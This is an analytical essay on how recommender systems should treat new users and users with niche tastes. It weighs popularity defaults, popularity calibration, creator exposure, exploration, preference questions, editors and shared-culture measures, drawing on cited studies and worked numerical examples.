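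If a good recommendation is worth the same to everyone, a utilitarian, who seeks the greatest total welfare, would choose the rule that pleases the most people. But a recommendation may be worth less to majority users, who would often find popular items on their own. If it is worth more than about 2.2 times as much to a minority user as to a majority user, even a utilitarian should prefer a rule that ignores group size to one that pleases the most people.

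Some philosophers hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view changes nothing for a single recommendation, because a disappointed majority user is as badly off as a disappointed minority user. It matters over many visits, because the service keeps disappointing minority users. If each of their successes counts as two, their success rate more than doubles and the overall rate falls by only about two percentage points. A mild correction lowers the overall rate only slightly because that rate is at its peak under the rule that pleases the most people, and it changes little close to the peak. Someone who gave absolute priority to the worse-off group would choose the cut-off that ignores group size, since any other cut-off leaves one group with a success rate below 69%.

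A third view is that every user should have the same chance of getting what she wants. This also supports ignoring group size, but only when combined with some concern for how well people do, since a coin toss that gave everyone a 50% chance would also make chances equal. Equal chances can also mean equal chances for people who do not yet know their own type. Each of them would have an 81% chance under the rule that pleases the most people and a 69% chance under the one that ignores group size. But that is little consolation to a longtime jazz listener who already knows which group she is in.

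The disagreement matters less if the disadvantage is brief. Averaging four independent signals with noise 1 gives one signal with noise 0.5, so a minority user's chance rises from 19% to 62% after four signals, and to 95% after sixteen. On a service where people click dozens of times a day, collecting these signals might take an afternoon. But clicks on a page full of popular items aren't independent or very informative, and the user has to stay long enough to make them.

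### How niche users fare

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They compared listeners who took at least 70% of their plays from niche songs with listeners who took at least 70% from popular ones, and counted anyone inactive for 30 days as having left. Close to half of the niche listeners left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular songs. The logs don't record why listeners left. Poor recommendations are one explanation, but a thin catalogue of niche music or a habit of using several services would produce the same gap.

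If recommendations are the cause, the problem reinforces itself. Applied to Haupt's 1,000 users, those rates leave 100 minority and 600 majority users. Because the minority is now a smaller share, the recommender needs stronger evidence before it offers the minority item, and at noise 1 the success rate of those who stayed falls from 19% to about 10%. In a mathematical model of this loop by Shashidhar and colleagues, a good match makes a group's members more likely to return and a poor match makes them less likely to, while the system keeps refitting itself to whoever turns up. Once the popular group exceeds a certain share of users, members of the niche group keep leaving until none remain. The threshold depends on how easily the system can tell the groups apart, and when they differ clearly enough, both stay. In simulations, requiring equal error rates for the two groups reduced the effect.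 This gives a utilitarian a reason to accept some correction, because a rule that pleases the most people now may later lose some of them.

Direct evidence on recommendation quality also supports correction, but the differences are modest. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) sorted 3,000 users each from a music, a film and an anime service into three equal groups by how much they liked popular items. The group that liked popular items least got the least accurate predictions on all three services and with both algorithms tested. For films, one algorithm's average error on a five-star scale was 0.80 stars for this group and 0.72 for the group that liked popular items most. This gap of 0.08 stars is statistically reliable, but few users would notice it.

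The difference in popularity was larger. Films recommended to the niche group were on average 64% more popular than the films in their histories, compared with 20% for the popular group. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because the same list of hits is a larger percentage increase over a history of obscure films. Recommendations can also be poor without a large rise in popularity. The music listeners with niche tastes had the smallest rise of the three groups and still got the least accurate predictions. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) had already reported that accuracy result for the same service, Last.fm.

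These tests ran research algorithms on public data. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) also tested commercial services and found no evidence of popularity bias on Spotify, Amazon Music or YouTube Music. The researchers opened twelve accounts on each service, four for each level of mainstream taste. Every account followed ten artists, played one song by each, and received its recommendations the next day. The closest result to a bias was on YouTube Music, where the average popularity score for the niche accounts rose from 52.8 to 58.0 out of 100. With only four accounts, that rise could easily be chance, and the study could also have missed a real bias of moderate size. The accounts also gave the services an unusually clear signal, since following ten artists by name leaves little noise in a user's data, and Haupt's recommender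 serves the minority well when there is little noise.

A clear signal does not always help, however. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) simulated children using YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents worry that the site teaches their children Russian instead of Kyrgyz. YouTube recommended mostly videos in other languages, even to accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons. Those accounts tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than accounts with no history. The results were similar in the capital and in a village where people rarely speak Russian. The study measured language, not popularity, so it can't show that a preference for popular items was the cause. But it does show that YouTube failed a minority whose preference was clear, and a better guess about new users would not have solved that problem.

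Recommender systems can serve niche users better without serving the majority worse. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* reports that data from very active users with niche tastes are especially valuable for improving recommendations to mainstream users too. Its method gives those users more weight in training. In Haupt's terms, better data can help both groups by reducing the noise, whereas moving the cut-off gives one group more successful recommendations and the other fewer.

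### Matching the popularity a user is used to

A service can give each user items about as popular as those she already chooses, rather than pushing everyone toward obscure items. Researchers call this popularity calibration. An early version, in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), adjusts each list to the user's tolerance for popular items. Schirmer and colleagues developed a finer measure and a way to use it to correct a working recommender.

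Their measure compares the whole spread of popularity in a user's history with the spread in her recommendations. Suppose half the songs recommended to a listener have 500 plays or fewer. If her recommendations match her habits, half the songs in her history should be at or below 500 plays too. If 80% of them are, the recommendations are too popular for her, and the gap at this point is 0.3. The popularity calibration error repeats the comparison at several points in the list, squares the gaps and averages them:

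PCE = (1/m) Σ (τ − τ̂)²

Here τ is the share of her recommendations at or below a given popularity, τ̂ is the share of her history at or below it, and m is the number of comparisons. Popularity lift compares only averages, so it can miss a mismatch that this measure detects. A listener who loves both chart hits and very obscure records might get only moderately popular songs, and her popularity lift could still be zero.

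To reduce the error, Schirmer and colleagues propose SPREE, a method that adjusts the numbers a trained model uses to represent a user as it makes recommendations, without retraining the model. They feed the model artificial histories made up only of popular items, then others made up only of unpopular ones, and use the difference between the average internal numbers as a direction of popularity. For each user, a second, simpler model estimates how far the recommendations are from the user's usual level of popularity, and SPREE shifts the user's numbers along that direction by a matching amount. Users whose recommendations are too obscure for them get more popular ones.

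SPREE was tested on check-ins at places in Tokyo, two sets of film ratings and a set of beer ratings. It cut the calibration error by between 4% and 16%, with the loss of ranking accuracy limited to 10%. Applying the same push away from popular items to every user more than doubled the error for the check-ins and the smaller film dataset, though it worked about as well as SPREE for the larger film dataset. For the films and beers, the uncorrected recommender on the whole recommended items slightly less popular than those in users' histories. A service that corrects for popularity bias without first measuring it may therefore move people away from what they like.

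Calibration is sensible for an established user with minority tastes, but it can't guide recommendations for a user without a history, because calibration error, like popularity lift, is undefined for her. Schirmer and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than five interactions, and users in their four datasets averaged between 144 and 216 interactions. A service could treat a newcomer as if she had the average user's history and recommend hits and lesser-known items in the usual proportions. But this is again a guess based on what people in general do, and it determines only how popular her items should be, not which ones she should get.

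A short history can also mislead. Calibration takes a user's past choices as the standard, including those the service prompted. If the student with the concert subscription has heard five famous pieces because the service started her on them, calibration will count this as a preference for famous pieces.

### What creators can claim

Calibration in this form does little for creators of less popular work, so their claims need a separate argument. SPREE left the average popularity of recommendations almost unchanged, because it moved popular items from some users to others. The 2021 study, however, reports that its version also reduced popularity bias across the catalogue.

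Schirmer and colleagues make an economic argument for correction. Streaming services typically pay creators according to how much people consume their work, so a song that nobody hears earns nothing. If some groups start with less exposure, as female artists historically have, a recommender that learns from past plays prolongs the disadvantage. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a model from the streaming service Deezer distributed recommendations very unequally over songs from Spotify playlists. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs get equal exposure and close to 1 when a single song gets everything, was 0.87. Songs common in the training data received more than their proportional share, and many rare ones got no recommendations.

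Inequality alone doesn't prove unfairness, because listeners may like some songs much more than others. The case for correction is stronger for new items, because no audience has judged them yet, so public preference can't justify passing over their makers. Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, studied how recommenders treat new items, for which they have only a description or picture. Among 12,601 electronics products treated as new, one model gave 27.6% of all places in users' top twenty to 50 products, and 1,326 products appeared in nobody's top twenty. The model had learned to favour products that resembled existing bestsellers. That resemblance was often a poor predictor of demand, so some products with only a handful of interested users took tens of thousands of places while others that people wanted went unseen.

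Meehan and Pauwels spread exposure more evenly by shrinking the differences in length between items' vectors, because a vector's length tends to correlate with the item's predicted popularity. Across three datasets and three models, the change in ranking accuracy for the top twenty items ranged from a gain of about 3% to a loss of about 13%, so treating new items more fairly does not always make recommendations less accurate.

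When correcting the pull toward popular items gives users worse recommendations, they can fairly object to it being done for the creators' sake. A listener opens a music service to hear music she will enjoy, and she has promised nothing to the artists she hasn't heard. If the service gives her a song she will probably like less, for the artist's sake and without telling her, it makes her support that artist with her time. She may be glad that new musicians get a chance and still object to helping them in this way.

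Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022), in *Who Pays?*, ask which users would lose out from such a correction. One efficient method recommends disadvantaged items mainly to users with varied tastes, who are more likely to accept them. Users with narrow tastes then see few of these items, and anyone who understands the system can avoid them by pretending to have narrow tastes. Farastu and colleagues discuss requiring a minimum number of disadvantaged items in every list, though people might learn to ignore those items, or capping how much any one user can lose.

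Users without clear tastes are at a disadvantage under such a scheme, because a lack of information about them can look like flexibility. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, show this in a model where the system must guarantee every item some exposure. Suppose half the known users value item A at 1 and item B at almost nothing, while the other half have the opposite tastes. Everyone values item C at 0.1. The system estimates a newcomer's value for A and for B at the average, about 0.5. Showing her C therefore seems to lose only about 0.4 in value, compared with 0.9 for a known user, so newcomers get C. But each newcomer actually loves either A or B, so she loses as much as a known user would. In the model, this loss can take away nearly everything a newcomer would have gained, even though the system is designed to protect its worst-off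 user.

The loss was smaller in a test with real data, in which Greenwood and colleagues recommended new computer science papers to researchers. They treated the interests of a random tenth of the researchers as unknown. The worst-off of this group already got such poor recommendations that guaranteeing every paper exposure made little further difference. When the system knew everyone's interests, the guarantee made recommendations only slightly worse until it came within about 10% of the strictest level possible. The loss was also smaller when readers' interests were more varied, because more papers then had readers who wanted them.

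Creators may not gain much from being recommended to newcomers. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) points out that an artist wants to reach new listeners who are receptive. A service could measure this by counting the people outside the artist's existing audience who were recommended a song and played all of it. A jazz pianist is more likely to find such listeners among people who already listen to similar records than among people whose tastes the service can't guess. To support unknown artists further, the service could put them in a labelled section that listeners choose to open, or pay for their promotion.

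## The case for finding out the user's taste first

A service can't calibrate recommendations to a user's history when she has none. A third position is that the service should therefore find out what she likes. People who hold it can accept that a popular title is the best single guess for a stranger, but they object to recommending popular titles again and again. A listener who gets the same hits as everyone else, and plays some of them, builds up a history much like everyone else's. After a month, the service may have little more information about her taste than it had on the first day.

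A service can learn a user's taste by asking her questions or by exploration, which means choosing some recommendations partly to learn what she likes. Questions take up her attention, and exploration gives her some worse recommendations. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how much it reveals and how long she stays to benefit.

### What makes an item informative

In *Getting to Know You*, Rashid, Albert and colleagues (2002) studied which films the recommendation site MovieLens should ask new users to rate. They wrote that a food recommender probably shouldn't ask new users whether they like vanilla ice cream, because most people do, and that a travel recommender shouldn't ask them about Burkina Faso, because they have probably never been there. A good question is one that new users can answer and that different people answer differently.

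Entropy measures how much people's answers differ. If a share *p* of viewers like a film and the rest dislike it, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

When a newcomer has seen a film, learning whether they liked it provides 1 bit of information if viewers split evenly and 0.29 bits if 95% of them like the film. Multiplying this by the chance that the newcomer has seen the film gives the question's average yield. The average is 0.23 bits for a film that 80% have seen and 95% of viewers like, and 0.05 bits for one that only 5% have seen and that splits its viewers evenly. A fairly well-known film, seen by 40% and liked by 60% of those, yields more than either, at 0.39 bits.

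Rashid and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which films to ask new users to rate, using 351 people who joined MovieLens. The site showed each person pages of ten films until they had rated ten. People who saw the most-rated films first needed 1.9 pages on average to reach ten ratings. Those who saw films ranked by a combination of popularity and entropy, a measure of how widely a film's ratings vary, needed 4.0. Ranking by entropy alone had failed in a pilot, where two users each looked through several hundred films before finding ten they could rate. In tests on past ratings, a similar combination gave the most accurate predictions for a given number of films shown, but popularity came close.

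Popular films are good ones to ask users about because many people have seen them. On MovieLens, ratings of the most-rated films were also about as divided as those of most other films. This weakens the common argument, repeated by Klimashevskaia and colleagues, that ratings of popular items carry little information because most people like those items. The argument may still hold where popularity is measured by likes rather than by the number of ratings, as it was on MovieLens.

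Entropy also doesn't measure whether an answer helps predict a user's other tastes. A film can divide its audience evenly for reasons unrelated to those tastes. Answers can also repeat much of the same information. Rashid and colleagues tried a method that looked for films similar to those a user had already rated. It found 57 films per user that people could rate, yet its predictions were about as accurate as those based on eight ratings of randomly chosen films. The researchers suspect that the answers revealed a lot about, say, a user's opinion of Star Trek films and very little about anything else.

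### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose a service recommends one title per visit and can choose between a hit and a title from a niche genre. One user in five has a taste for the genre. The chances of pleasing each kind of user are:

| | Users with the taste | Other users | Average newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Niche title | 90% | 20% | 34% |

60% of users like the hit and 40% don't, so the entropy of their reactions is nearly as high as possible. But both kinds of user like it equally often, so the service learns nothing about the genre from their reactions. It has to show the niche title to learn that, which lowers expected successes by 0.60 − 0.34 = 0.26.

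If we assume for now that one trial reveals the taste with certainty, users with the taste get niche titles on every later visit and everyone else gets hits. The average success rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The trial therefore gains 0.06 successes per later visit, which makes up for its initial loss after five such visits.

Many newcomers don't come back five times. If each visit has a one-in-five chance of being the last, the average newcomer returns four times, and the trial isn't worth running. Rarer tastes need more later visits to justify a trial. For a genre that only one user in twenty likes, the trial loses 0.365 successes on average and gains 0.015 per later visit, so it needs 25 later visits to make up the loss. Exploration is therefore least worthwhile for users whose tastes are furthest from the default, unless the service has some hint of what they like.

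A single reaction is rarely decisive, though. People with the taste like nine niche titles in ten, and people without it like one in five. If a newcomer likes the trial title, the probability that she has the taste rises from 20% to 53%. She then has a 57% chance of liking the next niche title, which is still below her 60% chance of liking a hit. Unless the service is willing to try another niche title, it should go back to recommending hits whatever the result of the trial.

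Suppose the service tries a second niche title on users who liked the first, and switches to niche titles for those who like both. The second trial loses only about 0.01 successes per newcomer, because few people get it and the niche title is almost as likely to please them as the hit. About 19% of newcomers pass both trials, and one in six of these doesn't have the taste. Of all the newcomers who do have the taste, 19% fail a trial and continue to get hits. The gain per later visit falls from 0.06 to about 0.036, and the service needs eight later visits to break even. It could do somewhat better by watching how people react after the switch and correcting its mistakes.

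Users lose less when a system tests their taste within a list of recommendations than with a single one. A niche title placed tenth displaces only the least useful of the ten, and Peng and colleagues calculated that a varied list was better for the user anyway. But the test also gives weaker evidence of taste, since a newcomer who ignores the tenth title may not have noticed it.

### Who pays for what the service learns

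In the example with a decisive trial, a user with the niche taste gains 0.3 expected successes immediately and on every later visit. The other four in five users each lose 0.4 and get nothing in return. A newcomer who expects to stay could agree to the trial in advance, much as people accept a medical test that will probably find nothing. That justification fails for someone who leaves after two visits, and it also fails when the service is learning about the item, because then the benefit goes mostly to other people.

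Large services do a lot of this second kind of exploration. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that distributes billions of trial showings among millions of new items. Few people would volunteer for this exploration because, as *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) explains, people would rather benefit from what others have found than explore themselves.

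*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows how a service can get people to explore anyway. In the paper's example, visitors arrive one at a time and choose between two options, and only the service sees how each choice turns out. The first option is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, and the second anything from −5 to 5. The first visitor takes the first option because its average value is 2, compared with 0 for the second.

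If the service publishes the result, the second visitor tries the second option only if the first was worth less than 0, which has a one-in-six chance. Otherwise everyone stays with the first option, even if the second would have been worth 5. If the service instead keeps the result private and recommends the second option whenever the first was worth less than 1, the chance that the second visitor tries the second option doubles to one in three. The visitor has no reason to refuse, because when the service makes this recommendation, the first option is worth 0 on average, the same as the second.

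The service can ask later visitors to explore even when the first option turned out better than that, because a recommendation of the second option may now mean that an earlier visitor tried it and did well. Kremer and colleagues say that the fourth visitor is the last who might explore in this example. Solving their condition gives the sixth, but either way the limit doesn't grow with the number of visitors. They cite the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

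The method depends on withholding information. If the first option turned out to be worth 0.9, the service sends the second visitor to an option it expects to be worth 0. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) write in *Fiduciary Bandits* that users could naturally see this as "a betrayal of trust". They propose a guarantee that each recommendation, given everything the system knows, has an expected value at least as high as that of the option the user would have chosen herself. The system can meet this guarantee with a lottery. If her usual option is worth 8 and two untested options are expected to be worth 10 and 5, the system can choose between the untested options at random, as long as it picks the stronger one at least 60% of the time.

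This guarantee would forbid the niche trial if the newcomer would otherwise have picked the hit. The trial has a 34% chance of pleasing her, compared with 60% for the hit, and no option is better than the hit, so combining the trial with others in a lottery can't make up the difference. However, the guarantee applies to each recommendation separately. A guarantee that covered her whole time on the service would allow the trial if she was likely to return often enough. This seems the right standard when the service is learning her taste for her own benefit. The stricter guarantee fits exploration for other people's benefit, at least where the stakes are high. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (2021) warns that in some medical settings, encouraging people to explore may violate the duty not to harm them. A dull video does much less damage, but a service should still be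 able to tell users that some of its recommendations are experiments.

Users' trust also limits how much a service can explore. *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) models a new film that is either good or bad, and calls a recommendation "spam" if the service doesn't yet know that the film is good. Suppose 40% of films are good, a good film is worth 1, and watching any film costs 0.5, so nobody would watch an unknown film without a recommendation. Suppose also that the service's own research identifies one good film in five before release. Under the paper's formula, a service whose research has found nothing can recommend the film to at most 29% of the first audience, because above that share a recommendation is too likely to be spam for anyone to follow it.

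If better research identified half of all good films, people would follow the service's recommendations even if it spammed half the first audience. But the service would no longer have a reason to do so, because a film that such research hadn't identified as good would probably be bad, and the first audience would lose more than later viewers gained. Che and Hörner give the example of Pandora, a music service that hires musicologists to classify songs by some 450 attributes. A service that knows its catalogue this well needs fewer users as testers.

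### Live experiments on exploration

*PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measured who gains and who loses from exploration on Facebook Watch, a video service. The system looked for creators a user had never engaged with but might like. It chose among them by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate at random for each option and shows the option with the highest draw. Options with uncertain success rates therefore get some chances. About 6% of the videos shown were exploratory.

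The researchers divided users into four groups, according to whether they saw exploratory videos and whether their recommendations came from a model trained on data from exploration. After four weeks, the differences from users who had neither were:

| | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Model trained on exploration data only | +0.28% | No significant change |
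| Both | No significant change | +3.50% |

A "strong connection" meant that a user had engaged with the same creator several times within a set period. The first row shows how much engagement fell when the recommender explored but didn't learn from the results. Users in the second row benefited from other people's exploration without doing any themselves. When users had both exploration and the benefit of other people's, engagement no longer fell and they formed more lasting connections, but there was no significant effect on whether they came back to the service.

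Four weeks may be too short to detect such an effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from several platforms, reports that when a social media service changes its ranking, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its eventual size.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports longer tests at Google, on a short-video platform with billions of users. Ordinary experiments divide only the users, so a new video that succeeds because one group explored it becomes available to the other group too. The researchers divided the videos as well, giving 5% of users access to 5% of the catalogue. The exploring group's feed reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it could no longer use those places and had to compete normally. Over three months, about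 50% more videos in the exploring group went on to collect at least 10,000 further positive reactions, and the increase was similar for those that reached 10 million.

To test whether users benefit from more choice, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is indirect evidence for exploration, because removing videos that already have an audience may not have the opposite effect of adding new ones. They also acknowledge that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off. In a more direct test, a ranking system that explored where it was uncertain steadily increased the number of satisfied daily users over six weeks. Users also responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

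None of these figures is specific to newcomers. The uncertainty estimates in Su and colleagues' system were higher for new and unpopular videos but had almost no correlation with how active a user was (0.02), so the system explored the catalogue much more than users' tastes. An operator who wants to learn newcomers' tastes can't assume that a general exploration system will do it.

Better targeting can make exploration more efficient. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) stopped a short-video service from showing a new video to users who seemed much less likely to enjoy it than its average viewer. The service then made 20% fewer exploratory recommendations, yet the number of videos it could recommend afterwards grew by 10%.

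Exploration also needs a sensible prior. Zhao (2026) reports in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* that services often start Thompson sampling by treating all success rates as equally likely, which in effect assumes that an untested item succeeds half the time. If proven items succeed far less often than that, the system keeps choosing untested ones. Zhao instead set the prior so that a new item had a chosen probability of beating the current best. In a live test on thumbnails at the games company Roblox, this wasted fewer showings and increased the share of showings that led people to play.

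Newcomers may tolerate exploration less than other users do. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, report that as variety increased, it stopped helping users with short histories sooner than it stopped helping others. But they used old data on films and music, and counted a recommendation as useful only if it included the item the user chose next, which penalises unfamiliar items.

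In *Exploration on Demand*, Bianchi (2025) had a language model play 300 film viewers and choose between a familiar list and an exploratory one. With ten films in their history, 38% to 48% preferred the exploratory list, depending on its length. With fifty films, 61% to 73% did. The viewers were simulated, and both lists were poor because the system almost never recommended a film the real person had gone on to rate highly. Still, the pattern is plausible. Newcomers have no reason yet to trust an unfamiliar recommendation, which is another reason to ask about their taste first.

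### Asking instead of trying

Asking users what they like can reveal their tastes without making them sit through films they dislike. In Bianchi's system, a new user chooses keywords, which the software converts into a vector. The software compares this vector with groups of films that have similar descriptions and picks films at random from the three closest groups. The user can later switch exploration on or off.

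Users can give a recommender more information by writing what they want in their own words than by choosing keywords or clicking. The father who lends his phone to his daughter could write that the cartoons are for her and that he wants documentaries in the evening, which would be clearer than any number of clicks. But the software has to interpret the whole sentence. If it averaged the vectors of the words, as Bianchi's does with keywords, "nothing violent" would push the recommendations toward violent films. Written controls also help most when a user already knows what she wants and can describe it.

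People's answers can be wrong, too. Some say they like documentaries because they want to be the sort of person who watches them. In the niche genre example, suppose the service asks newcomers whether they like the genre, and 80% of those who do say yes. If 10% of the others also say yes, giving niche titles to everyone who says yes gains only 0.016 successes per visit, compared with 0.06 if everyone answered correctly. If 15% of the others say yes, it gains nothing.

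Even then, asking helps the system choose whom to explore with. Among people who say yes, a niche title now has a 60% chance of success, the same as the hit. Trying niche titles with them therefore loses no successes on average, whereas trying them with every newcomer loses 0.26 successes per person. Only 15% of the people without the taste have to take part, so asking first also removes most of the unfairness of exploration.

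*Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier* (2025) points out that questions interrupt people and that not everyone will answer them. In Rashid and colleagues' test, 49 of the 351 newcomers gave up before they finished signing up. Netflix and TikTok still show popular titles to people who skip the questions, so asking reduces the number of users who get the popularity default but doesn't replace it.

A service can ask fewer questions if it chooses each one based on the previous answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) does this with a model of how preferences go together, learned from people whose full preferences are known. If people who like slow films usually also like subtitles, the system can infer something about both from one answer and use the next question to ask about something else. This saves typical users effort, but the inferences will be wrong for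 someone with an unusual combination of tastes, so the service still needs to watch what she does.

A more basic objection is that some people can't say what they like. The student with a free subscription to a concert service can't name her favourite composers, and if the service requires an answer, she may pick the only name she recognises. The service would then be steering her back to popular music, but on the basis of what looks like her own choice.

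The service can learn about a new user's taste by offering her a choice. It might play half a minute of a string quartet and half a minute of an organ piece, then ask which she would rather continue with. She needs no vocabulary or previous experience to answer. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) builds a sign-up process from paired choices and questions about items' attributes. It reports that asking about attributes as well as items improves recommendations for new users.

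This answers part of the objection. A choice between two clips records a reaction, and the student can have a reaction before she has a taste. But people will pick one of two clips even when neither means anything to them, so one choice doesn't show that there was anything to discover. The service could repeat the comparison later with other quartets and other organ pieces. If she keeps choosing the quartets, the service can use that preference, although its own clips may have helped form it. If her choices are no more consistent than coin tosses, more questions of this kind won't help, and the service has to choose what to play her some other way.

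## The case for editors, shared culture, or no recommendation

If questions and trials reveal no taste, a service still has to decide what to show a newcomer. Some people think it should not decide by counting other people's plays, even if the count predicts her behaviour fairly well. They might instead have an editor choose, use the opening page to give citizens some culture in common, leave the page empty, or list items by date.

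### An editor against an algorithm

Editors claim to know things about an article that clicks don't yet reveal, such as whether the story is important. Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, tested editors' choices against an algorithm's on the website of a German news outlet with more than 20 million visitors a month. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in a working paper of the same title, describe the method in detail. The homepage listed about 80 articles in an order that an editor chose. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly assigned each visit to either the editor's order or a version that kept the editor's first three articles in place and let an algorithm choose the fourth from the rest. The algorithm typically moved an article up ten places.

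The algorithm followed a design that Google engineers published in 2010. It estimated how likely a reader was to click on each of several hundred categories of news, using her own past clicks and what other readers were clicking at the time. Without a record of her clicks, it relied entirely on other readers' clicks. For readers it had no record of, the experiment therefore compared an editor's choices with a form of defaulting to popular news.

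In that comparison, readers with up to about three recorded visits clicked more on the editor's fourth article than on the algorithm's. The algorithm's article did better from around five visits, and at fifty it got 18.5% more clicks. Data beyond that made little difference. The algorithm also narrowed the range of topics people read, mainly because it used their own past clicks. Peukert and colleagues calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

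These percentages describe small numbers of clicks. The fourth place attracted about 0.027 clicks per visit, so a gain of 18.5% is roughly one extra click in 200 visits. The average result also depends on which readers are included. Across all visits, the algorithm's article got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor's. When Claussen and colleagues compared visits by the same reader, the algorithm's article got about 4% more, but this comparison excludes people who came only once. A site with many one-time visitors could lose clicks by replacing its editor with the algorithm.

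The editor's advantage with unknown readers came from those with unusual reading habits. Without personal data, the algorithm did as well as the editor for readers whose earlier clicks were close to the average, but worse for readers far from it. When more people had visited the site the day before, recommendations based on other readers' clicks improved only for readers near the average. This supports the complaint that recommending popular content fails people with minority tastes, but it is less clear why an editor who shows everyone the same page would serve them better. Perhaps editors gave the fourth place to stories that interest people whatever they usually read, while the algorithm chose a category that was doing well that day.

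Editors also did better when the news was surprising, as when Germany's coalition talks took an unexpected turn or German athletes won gold at the Winter Olympics. Because of a programming error, the algorithm received no new personal data for the first six days of January 2018, and its article got about 11% fewer clicks than the editor's. A news site's information about an established reader can apparently go out of date within days.

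The experiment is strong evidence about clicks on one news site, but it can't show whether the editor's readers were better informed. The editors watched the site's traffic figures closely, so their judgement already took popularity into account. The algorithm measured popularity by category, and a plain list of the most-read articles might have done better. The count of visits began with the experiment, so many of the "unknown" readers were probably long-time readers with settled habits. According to *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), a summary of the study, experienced editors did better than less experienced ones, so the result also depends on the editor.

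Editors probably have less of an advantage with films and music than with news, because a news story may be an hour old when the site has to place it, whereas a film may have ten years of ratings. Editors can't choose individually for millions of people, but that matters less for newcomers, who can all get the same page because they have no history. An editor at the concert service could pick pieces that show the student how varied classical music is, which a count of plays isn't designed to do. But editors can choose only from works they know, and one person's taste would decide what thousands of beginners hear first.

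### Giving people works in common

The German experiment judged editors by what readers wanted to click on. In *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022) start instead from what a democratic society needs, drawing on the principles of public service media (non-profit broadcasters such as the BBC). In their view, recommendations add up over time and shape the culture of a whole population. A society of many groups needs its members to know something of one another's cultures and share some experiences, and a system that gives each person whatever suits her best isn't designed to provide either.

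They propose a measure called commonality. Experts first choose categories that deserve a wider audience, such as films by women or films from West Africa. The commonality of a category is the probability that every user becomes familiar with it:

C = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₘ

Here *m* is the number of users, and each F is one user's familiarity with the category after she has looked through her recommendations. The measure assumes that she starts at the top of her list and, after each item, continues to the next with probability γ. F is the expected share of the category's items that she has reached when she stops. If the category has only one film and it is at position *k* on her list, F is γ^(*k*−1). The system's overall score is the average of C across the chosen categories.

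Suppose there are three users, γ is 0.8, and the category contains one film:

| | Position of the film for each user | Familiarity of each user | Average familiarity | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position for everyone | 4, 4, 4 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Personalised positions | 1, 1, 21 | 1, 1, 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The personalised lists show the film to more people on average, but their commonality is less than a tenth as high because the third user almost never gets that far down.

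A popularity list would also show all three users the same films. But if this film isn't a hit, it might be in fiftieth place for everyone, and its commonality would be practically zero. The majority decides what people have in common through a popularity list, whereas commonality lets editors pick the categories, so many people can come to know a work that few would have found.

Ferraro and colleagues calculated commonality for about twenty ranking methods on MovieLens data, using categories of films that recommenders tend to neglect. Methods that predicted users' tastes better tended to have lower commonality, with a rank correlation of −0.45. The most accurate method had very low commonality, and the least accurate, a random ordering, had much higher commonality. In a closer comparison of three methods, random ordering had the highest commonality in most categories, but a popularity list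 had the highest for films by women and films from North Africa.

Random lists do well on this measure, which points to a weakness in it, since nobody would use them to build a shared culture. The measure multiplies users' probabilities of becoming familiar with a category, so the score falls sharply if even one user has a low probability. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge this and call their approach "very conservative". If each of the 6,040 MovieLens users had a 99% chance of becoming familiar with a category, its commonality would be only about 4 in 10²⁷. The measure can be used to rank systems, but its value doesn't show how much culture people share.

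Commonality also counts categories rather than individual works. If two users each see a different film in the same category, commonality is the same as if both had seen the same film, even though they would have no film in common to talk about. A service that wanted people to share particular works would have to choose those works and put them on everyone's page.

The public-service argument applies to established users as much as to newcomers, since a culture that only newcomers encounter isn't shared. It is therefore a stronger argument for giving a few places on every page to common works than for creating a special page for people without clear tastes. Newcomers lose the least from this because the system has no good personal guess to give up. They still lose something, since someone whose tastes are unknown is more likely to enjoy a popular film than an obscure one.

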